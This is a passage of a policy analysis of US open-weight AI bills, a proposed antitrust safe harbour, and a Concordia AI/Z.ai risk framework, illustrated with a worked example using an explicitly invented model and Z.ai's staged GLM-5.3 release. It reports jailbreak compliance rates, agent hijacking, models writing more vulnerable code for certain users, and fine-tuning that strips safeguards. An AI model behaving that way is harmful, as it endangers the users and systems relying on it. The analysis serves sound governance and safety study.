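The risk assessment would cover Americans' personal and company data, supply chains, accuracy and censorship, safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

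Evans says the bill includes "common sense consumer protections", but the duties his office lists all fall on the Commerce Department, not on developers. An American company could publish a model without testing it and still benefit from the promotion. The risk assessment covers only foreign models, although an American model that helps someone build a weapon is just as dangerous. Mark MacCarthy argues against the White House exemption because publishing weights does not make a model safer, and his argument applies here too. Commerce could assess American models for the same misuse risks with little extra work, since it would already be comparing their capabilities.

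### What makes an open model "qualified"

Evans's office says the bill defines "qualified open models" as those that "U.S. persons" develop and make available. The definition excludes models from "covered nations" and entities they control. US defence procurement law uses the term "covered nation" for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The office mentions no condition on the licence, training data or code, so by its description an American model needs only published weights to qualify. Llama 2 would qualify even though Meta requires the largest companies to ask for permission to use it. Mixtral has a permissive licence but would not qualify, because Mistral is French.

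A nationality test is easy to apply when one company trains a model from scratch, but many developers start from someone else's model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models. If the "developer" is whoever trained the model last, an American firm could fine-tune Kimi K3 for a week and Commerce would have to promote the result, including any censorship or hidden flaws it inherited. If everyone who contributed counts, Inkling might fail the test because Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5.

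Anyone can repost open weights, so the exclusion makes sense only if "make available" refers to the original release. Otherwise a Chinese cloud company could disqualify gpt-oss by hosting it.

If the aim is to help American industry, preferring American models is reasonable, but adding a licence condition would serve that aim better. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. Restrictive licences are therefore probably one of the barriers that Commerce would have to identify, and a definition that required permissive terms would give American developers a reason to drop restrictive ones.

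### Whether promotion would raise adoption

Chinese open models have spread largely because they are cheap, and Commerce cannot change that by coordinating with companies. The main tools Evans's office lists are policy advice and publicity, and it does not mention subsidies or public purchasing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) also emphasises advice and publicity.

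Publicity has had little visible effect so far. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models, and that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked. Yet on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, Chinese labs' share of tokens rose from peaks of nearly 30% in 2025 to more than 45% by April 2026. OpenRouter's customers may care less about security than a bank does, and the share might have grown faster without the warning. Still, these figures don't suggest that another official report would turn many buyers away.

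Comparing open models with each other might help more. CAISI tested DeepSeek against four American models, GovConExec reports, and only one of them, gpt-oss, had open weights. A hospital choosing a model to run on its own servers could use the result for gpt-oss, which resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, but not the finding that GPT-5 was safer. Evans's bill would require the Commerce Department to compare open models with each other. It would also require the department to publish its results, which its testing centre has stopped doing.

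Commerce would also have private findings to check. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. The consultancy Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The importance of these increases depends on each model's normal rate. If a model usually writes severe flaws into 4% of its programs, a 50% increase takes it to 6%. A buyer would want to know both rates, and how an American model did on the same test.

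The results also do not show that anyone planted the flaws. The Manhattan Institute suggests that weak resistance to jailbreaks may be deliberate, but accepts that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

### From the subcommittee to the end of the Congress

The bill moved quickly at first. On 1 September, five days after Evans introduced it, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it and sent it to the full committee. Govly's *CMT Subcommittee Markup* (2026) describes that session's bills as a bipartisan package and says members forwarded several by voice vote.

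The House then left for the midterm elections a day early because Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled votes, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Other AI bills had stalled later in the process. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that bills the House Science Committee approved in July had still not reached the floor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican leading that effort, hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

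As of early December, there was no public record of a full-committee vote on Evans's bill, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) lists it as still in committee. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bipartisan session in September gives the idea some chance of surviving the change, though the new majority may be more interested in adding safety duties.

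### An exemption without a definition

Another House bill would reward openness whatever the developer's nationality. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, H.R. 8094, which the Democrat Don Beyer introduced in March with a Republican and another Democrat, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write disclosure rules for AI developers. They would have to describe their training data, the model's purpose and limits, the computing power it used, and its performance on questions about subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. The rules would apply to a company if its model meets any one of four conditions:

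- it performs very well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, consumers or civil rights, or someone could easily modify it to do so
- it has more than 10 million monthly users
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- the company used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train it, including later fine-tuning

One sentence then exempts any "fully open-source model" from the rules. The bill defines 11 terms, including "minor" and "senior", but not this one.

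The word "fully" must exclude some downloadable models, because the download condition would have little point if all of them were exempt. It might exclude only models with restrictive licences, like Llama, or it might also exclude models like Mixtral, whose developers keep the training code and data private. The FTC would presumably have to choose, and a company that disagreed could challenge the decision in court.

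The choice of definition matters because the exemption removes all the bill's disclosure duties. If "fully open-source" follows the Open Source AI Definition, a developer must already publish its code and describe its data, so the public loses little there. But that definition makes evaluation results optional, so the developer would not have to report how the model performed on tests involving weapons or cyberattacks. If a permissive licence on the weights is enough, the developer could also withhold all information about its training data. The European Union avoids this by requiring exempt developers to publish a summary of their training content.

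The two exemptions also help different models. Europe's exemption ends at $10^{25}$ FLOP, so it helps smaller models. H.R. 8094 places no duties on a model that meets none of the four conditions, so its exemption matters only for models that are large, popular or potentially dangerous. An open model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would not be exempt in Europe but could be exempt in the United States.

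The bill also leaves a gap when a company builds on someone else's model. If the company is subject to the rules, it must link to the original developer's disclosures and report its own significant changes. But if it turns an exempt open model into a closed chatbot with 20 million users, the original developer has published no disclosures to link to, and the bill does not clearly require the company to provide the missing information.

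The best argument for the exemption is that the bill also covers non-profits. A research group could give away a small model, see it pass 10 million downloads a month, and then face federal paperwork. Congress could solve that problem with a narrower exemption that does not excuse the largest developers. It could limit the exemption to non-profits and small firms, or require every developer to publish its safety results. Any company with the money for $10^{26}$ operations could also pay to summarise its data.

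Beyer and nine other members from both parties asked House leaders in September to move quickly on AI legislation, including this bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

Under the Manhattan Institute's October 2026 plan, a company would owe the public open weights in return for a legal privilege. Leading labs want to work together against theft and distillation of their models, but antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate. For example, if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to refuse the same customers on suspicion of distillation, one of those customers might sue them for an illegal boycott.

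The labs have therefore asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. In return for this protection, a lab would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they pass independent risk evaluations. Participation would be voluntary.

| | Open-Source AI Leadership Act | H.R. 8094 | Safe harbour plan |
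|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer gains | Government promotion | Freedom from disclosure rules | Protection when cooperating with rivals |
| Condition | American developer, open model | "Fully open-source" model | Capable open weights on a schedule |
| Safety test before release | None listed by the sponsor | None | Independent evaluation |

American labs release open models as one-offs, so a start-up choosing a model cannot know whether a successor will follow. The fixed schedule would let it plan ahead, and competition between hosting companies would lower the price. If the licence allowed it, American developers could also train on the models' outputs, which the terms for closed models forbid.

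It is less certain that the labs would accept. OpenAI and Google already publish some open weights, so they might give up little. Anthropic sells closed models, so publishing weights would give customers an alternative to its own product, though it also complains most about distillation. The protection may also be worth less than it appears. The Cato Institute explains that existing law already shields companies from antitrust enforcement when they share information about cyber threats, and the draft Great American AI Act would extend that law to 2035. As Congress permits more cooperation without conditions, labs have less reason to publish weights in return.

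That draft would instead require AI firms to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to advanced models that find and fix flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This would help some defenders without publishing weights, but it wouldn't help a hospital or university that wants to run its own model.

### How strong and how safe

The Manhattan Institute sets three requirements for the released models. They must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. It argues that some models can meet all three but concedes that the range of such models is narrow.

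Timing alone makes it narrow. Suppose a lab publishes the weights of a closed model $a$ months after launching it, Chinese open models take $g$ months to match it, and the lab repeats this every $T$ months. If $a$ is smaller than $g$, the share of the time that the newest American release is ahead is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{g-a}{T}\right),$$

and otherwise it is zero. With a release every six months:

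| Age of the model when published | Chinese models 5 months behind | Chinese models 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 83% | 100% |
| 3 months | 33% | 100% |
| 6 months | 0% | 50% |
| 9 months | 0% | 0% |

The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag in cyberattack ability includes five months, and the lag in general ability might grow to nine. A lab that published only year-old models would meet a release schedule without ever beating the Chinese competition. To beat it, labs would have to release models while they could still sell them at a premium and while the weights would be most useful to a rival.

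The safety requirement is harder to meet when a model must also beat the best Chinese ones. Thinking Machines argued that open models comparable to Inkling already existed. A lab that must beat the Chinese models can make that argument only if its model is better at ordinary work but no better at dangerous tasks. This may be hard to achieve in coding, since Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking despite Moonshot's filtering.

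A fixed limit would also be strict. If evaluators used OpenAI's "High" level as the limit, a lab would need a model that outperforms the latest Chinese releases in general work but gives less help in biology than ChatGPT agent did in 2025. Filtering the training data might make this possible, since knowledge of viruses matters less to a programmer than skill with code. A model could therefore probably meet both requirements for biology, but this is much more doubtful for cyberattacks.

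### If the test and the schedule conflict

Under the plan, a model must pass testing before its release, so a failed test should delay the release. But the plan appeals to users mainly because it is predictable, and customers who had prepared for the release date could press a lab to meet it.

The labs' incentives depend on whether they keep the safe harbour after a failure. If a lab loses its protection when it misses a release, it has a strong reason to want its model to pass. If it keeps the protection, a lab that would rather not publish could submit its most dangerous model, fail, and keep cooperating with its rivals. A sensible rule would let a lab that fails keep the protection only if it then submits its strongest model that might pass. The schedule would set the date of the test and, after a failure, of the next attempt, but would not guarantee the release of any particular model.

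Congress would also need to set a minimum standard of ability, or a lab could satisfy the plan with a weak model each year. Evaluators should apply the standard as it stood on the day of submission, so that an American developer doesn't fail because a Chinese lab released something better during, say, a two-month evaluation.

The evaluator's independence matters more here than in OpenAI's review of gpt-oss, because the result would decide whether a company keeps a legal privilege. A White House that wants American open models to succeed might pressure the government's testing centre. Private evaluators depend on the labs for access and sometimes for income.

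A third possibility is for the independent verification organisations proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, to test models for the safe harbour, provided they examine versions trained not to refuse requests. Saxena reports that the bill would require developers of the largest models to submit to review by these organisations. Lau and colleagues write that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner.

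## The risk thresholds for open weights from Concordia AI and Z.AI

A plan that makes publication depend on a safety evaluation needs a rule for what each result means. Tse and colleagues proposed one in their November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that specialises in AI safety and governance, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework is voluntary and applies only to open-weight models that approach or match the best models in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology.

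It adapts a general framework for frontier models that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. Many steps in the general version assume that the developer can choose who uses a model, monitor what they do and withdraw it. Tse and colleagues replaced the steps that no longer work once the weights are public.

### What the two organisations stand to gain

Z.ai's annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion in July 2026, and it releases its models under permissive licences to attract users and developers, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. A general limit on open weights would threaten that strategy, so Z.ai has an interest in a framework that allows most releases and leaves the decision to the developer. Z.ai could also cite the framework to the American congressional committees that want Chinese models out of federal systems.

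Concordia describes itself as an independent social enterprise. It published a guide to responsible open-sourcing in 2024, and Z.ai, a leading developer, has now endorsed similar ideas. Five of the framework's eight named contributors work for Concordia, so its role went beyond sponsoring a company document. But Concordia would find it awkward to publicly call one of Z.ai's releases a mistake.

### Four factors and one judgement

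Tse and colleagues define a threshold as a boundary for unacceptable risk. To decide whether a model has crossed one, a developer considers four factors:

- Deployment environment (E): where people run the model, under what rules, and whether anyone can oversee them.
- Threat source (T): who or what could trigger harm, including criminals, careless operators and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability (C): what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible when nobody adds further safeguards.
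- Societal resilience (R): how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through better network defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when

$$g(E, T, C) > R.$$

Here $g$ stands for the developer's overall judgement. Tse and colleagues give no formula or units, and they recommend weighing the factors together rather than setting a separate test for each.

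The same model can therefore be acceptable in a well-defended society and unacceptable in a poorly defended one. This makes sense for a service that a company offers country by country. It is harder to apply to downloadable weights, which reach every country on the same day, so a cautious developer would have to judge the risk by the resilience of the least prepared places.

### Why the line is lower for open weights

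Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They give three reasons, one for each factor that creates risk.

First, a closed provider's screening and monitoring absorb some of the danger, and a downloaded copy has neither unless its operator adds them.

Second, a release reaches every kind of attacker at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. The stronger groups can strip a model's safeguards and repost it, which helps the weaker ones.

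Third, an open-weight model's risk depends on the most it could do after someone retrains it, which may be far more than the released version will do. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on this principle.

A developer can account for the third reason, retraining, either by testing an altered version of the model or by lowering the threshold for the version it ships, but doing both in full counts the same danger twice. The first two reasons still justify a somewhat lower threshold for a model tested in its altered form, because a closed provider with an equally capable model could at least watch for abuse.

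Open weights also help defenders, and Tse and colleagues accept that thresholds might rise over time if outside researchers get good at finding threats. The overall effect on risk depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers' tools.

### Green, yellow and red

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with the safeguards removed | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
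| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra protection from the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, give vetted researchers access, restrict downloads to approved users, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, an outcome that the general framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

The yellow zone differs most from its counterpart for closed models, because the publisher of an open model has only the protection it built in before release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that little of that protection survives. Attackers have used fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat some of the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Even filtering the training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later.

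The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them calls for the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. A model at the same level needs standard tests and shared safety guidance. For a model well below that level, simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry are enough. This spares small developers the cost of tests designed for the strongest models.

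### Heron in the scheme

Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, illustrates how these parts work together. The figures here are also invented because Tse and colleagues give none.

Heron's developer asks it to break into a simulated company network. As shipped, Heron succeeds in 4% of attempts, because it usually refuses. After the developer trains Heron not to refuse and to hack better, it succeeds in 45%. For a closed model, the developer would set the yellow line at 50% and the red line at 80%.

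If Heron stays closed, users can get it to succeed in about 4% of attempts, so it is green. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the relevant success rate is 45%, which is still under the closed model's yellow line. But the developer won't be able to cut off attackers, so it lowers the lines to 30% and 60%, and Heron becomes yellow.

The developer gives security teams at banks and hospitals API access to Heron for three months, and they repair the flaws it finds. Afterwards, the altered Heron still breaks into the simulated network 45% of the time. Only the resilience of the outside world has changed, so the developer must judge whether enough organisations have made their repairs. It decides that they have and publishes the weights.

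Six months later, another company trains Heron further and gets it to succeed in 65% of attempts. Heron is now red, but the company that released it can no longer suspend the release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the response must shift to hosts, defenders and others outside that company.

The outcome depended mostly on the size of the reduction. With a yellow line at 46% instead of 30%, Heron would have been green from the start, and the framework gives a developer no way to choose between those two figures.

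### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues give one real example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. They report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, Z.ai then offered broader access and an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

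According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the stage after a model's main training run. The scores below come from the card. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn flaws into attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
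|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Z.ai tested its own model, but its ExploitBench figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with those the US government's testing centre published in July. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to mean much, since it comes from a single run of 1,507 tasks. The gain on ExploitBench is much larger. On a third test, ExploitGym, Z.ai converted the time limits using each model's writing speed. This let GLM-5.3 produce almost three times as much text as Kimi K3, so the comparison favours GLM-5.3.

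Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, and all of its gains came from post-training. Two months of Z.ai's further post-training more than doubled the model's score for building attacks, whereas OpenAI's extra cybersecurity training had hardly improved gpt-oss. This supports the rule that a developer should judge weights by what a well-resourced group could develop from them. It also shows that the rule is hard to follow, because few pre-release tests will match two months of a leading lab's best efforts.

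Some details of the framework's account are less well supported. Its only source for the staged release is a statement Z.ai posted on 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. The statement is evidence of what the company planned, but not that it finished its evaluations. The model card reports no test of a version of the model with refusals removed.

Vetted security partners also do not seem to have had GLM-5.3 to themselves for long, if at all. Before the weights were released, SiliconANGLE reported that the model was already available through Z.ai's subscription service for programmers. Subscribers may have had a more restricted version than the partners, since Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

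The trusted-access programme is also hard to reconcile with publication, since Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the arrangement temporary guardrails, in contrast to the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

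Z.ai might have had three reasons to consider the weights safer to publish on 28 August than on 14 August. The first is stronger refusals, but these could have made little difference to a determined attacker. The second is that evaluations showed less danger than Z.ai feared, but then the results would be worth publishing. The third is that defenders had used the time well. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects and offered to scan the code of other projects. Those findings are useful once somebody repairs the flaws.

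Two weeks is very little time for that. Commey's head-start formula, with the rates used earlier for Thinking Machines' staged path, gives defenders only a 14% chance of being ready first. The delay was better suited to testing than to preparing the world for the result.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, whom Tse and colleagues thank for his feedback on the framework, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying a release of weights on safety grounds before. The precedent may matter more than what the two-week delay achieved, because the next developer that delays will have less to explain to its shareholders.

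By a later count on its Hugging Face page, people had posted 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and downloaded the model about 410,000 times in a month. The smallest version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, so the framework's second group, skilled developers with one server, could run it. GLM-5.3 is probably the open model that an American developer found about as good as the early Mythos at building attacks.

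Z.ai kept one form of control over GLM-5.3. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review, whose scope Z.ai decides, before they can host the model commercially. This follows the framework's reasoning that hosting companies are the main remaining point of control, but it applies only to the largest of them, which are also Z.ai's strongest competitors in selling access to the model. Because of this condition, GLM-5.3 does not meet the Open Source AI Definition. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, has an ordinary MIT licence.

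### Where the scheme is weak

Without numbers, a developer can let its judgement favour the result it already wants. Z.ai could place a model in the green zone by taking a generous view of the world's resilience, and an outsider would have no figure to dispute. With numbers, a developer would still have to use judgement, as Heron shows, but it would have to state its margin in advance, and critics could then compare one release with the next.

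The developer also applies the framework to itself. Tse and colleagues recommend internal committees and want auditors to have full access to the weights, but they call for a third-party audit only when a model exceeds the best closed models. GLM-5.3 matched those models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, so Z.ai could reasonably conclude that it needed no outside audit. The developers with most reason to use this framework trail the closed frontier, so its strictest requirement rarely applies to them.

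Tse and colleagues leave out loss-of-control risk, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if the evidence changes. The omission is questionable, because a company can switch off a closed model that misbehaves but not every copy of an open one. The danger may be remote for current models, but this difference in control exists whether or not there is evidence of past accidents.

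The zones also don't account for benefits, although Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh them. A model that would greatly help hospitals falls in the same zone as an equally dangerous one that would only raise its developer's share price.

### Tiers that public institutes would set

Özcan and colleagues had proposed a similar set of access tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, which dates from July 2025 and appeared as a preprint in February 2026. They would leave most models open. Credentialed researchers could download a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, much as approved scientists can obtain medical records from the UK Biobank. Others could work with a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them access to the weights. A model would stay private if no tier made it safe.

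The main difference is over who sets the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure, possibly using classified information from security agencies, because companies reach incompatible decisions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks do not measure the danger Anthropic had in mind, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems, though it does show that Anthropic's reason for caution had no effect on DeepSeek.

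Independent institutes would remove the conflict of interest in Z.ai's position, but experts would still disagree. Özcan and colleagues describe two expert reports from 2025, one by the US National Academies and one by the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise, but RAND was much more worried, partly because the two studied different kinds of model. An institute would have to decide which kind its threshold covers before setting a number.

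Verified downloads are also less secure than the comparison with medical records suggests. If one approved researcher leaks the weights, the model is effectively open and the developer loses the control it was trying to keep. The sandbox is safer because the weights never leave it, but it prevents some of the uses that make open models valuable, such as running them on private data without an outside host.

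Özcan and colleagues also argue that publishing training data and code along with the weights can aid misuse by making retraining easier, which counts against the Open Source AI Definition. On that view, a more open release may need a stricter threshold, whereas the EU's AI Act and Beyer's bill in Congress reward openness with lighter duties.

### What TC260 advises

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addresses open models in its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell people about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and specify which uses they prohibit.

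This advice covers responsibility after release and sets no level of ability at which a developer should keep the weights private. It could help a careful company that did not know a model's weaknesses. Bans on particular uses are harder to enforce, and Tse and colleagues cite research showing that such restrictions often disappear when people modify a model and upload it again.

The framework helps a developer decide whether to publish, and TC260's advice applies after publication, so the two complement each other with little overlap.

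### Keeping the thresholds current

TC260, a national committee, can update its advice without new legislation by issuing a new version that replaces the last. Tse and colleagues discuss version 2.0 in their text and cite version 3.0, dated 14 September 2026, in their bibliography.

Özcan and colleagues expect formal international standards, such as ISO standards, to take too long, so they propose that the safety institutes publish thresholds and test methods in the meantime. Their model for the reviews is the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. They would allow stronger models into the open tiers if better tracing or watermarking made misuse easier to attribute.

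Tse and colleagues leave the updating to developers, who should test again whenever they change the training data, post-training, model design, tools or release method. Developers should also periodically review whether the accumulated risk from many releases has shifted the threshold. Tse and colleagues don't specify how often to do this review or who should check that it took place.

Their lighter treatment of weaker models creates another difficulty, because the frontier moves. Suppose that when Heron's developer tests it, Heron breaks into the simulated network in 45% of attempts and the best closed models do so in 50%. Heron is close to the frontier, so it gets the standard tests. A year later the best closed models succeed in 95% of attempts, and another company builds a model exactly as capable as Heron. That model is now well below the frontier, so a simplified evaluation would be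 enough, even though it can break into the same networks. The lighter treatment is justified if companies have strengthened those networks during the year. Otherwise, the new model belongs in the yellow zone, and a simplified evaluation may never detect that. A developer could avoid this by testing every model against the yellow and red lines first, and using the comparison with the frontier only to decide how much further testing to do.
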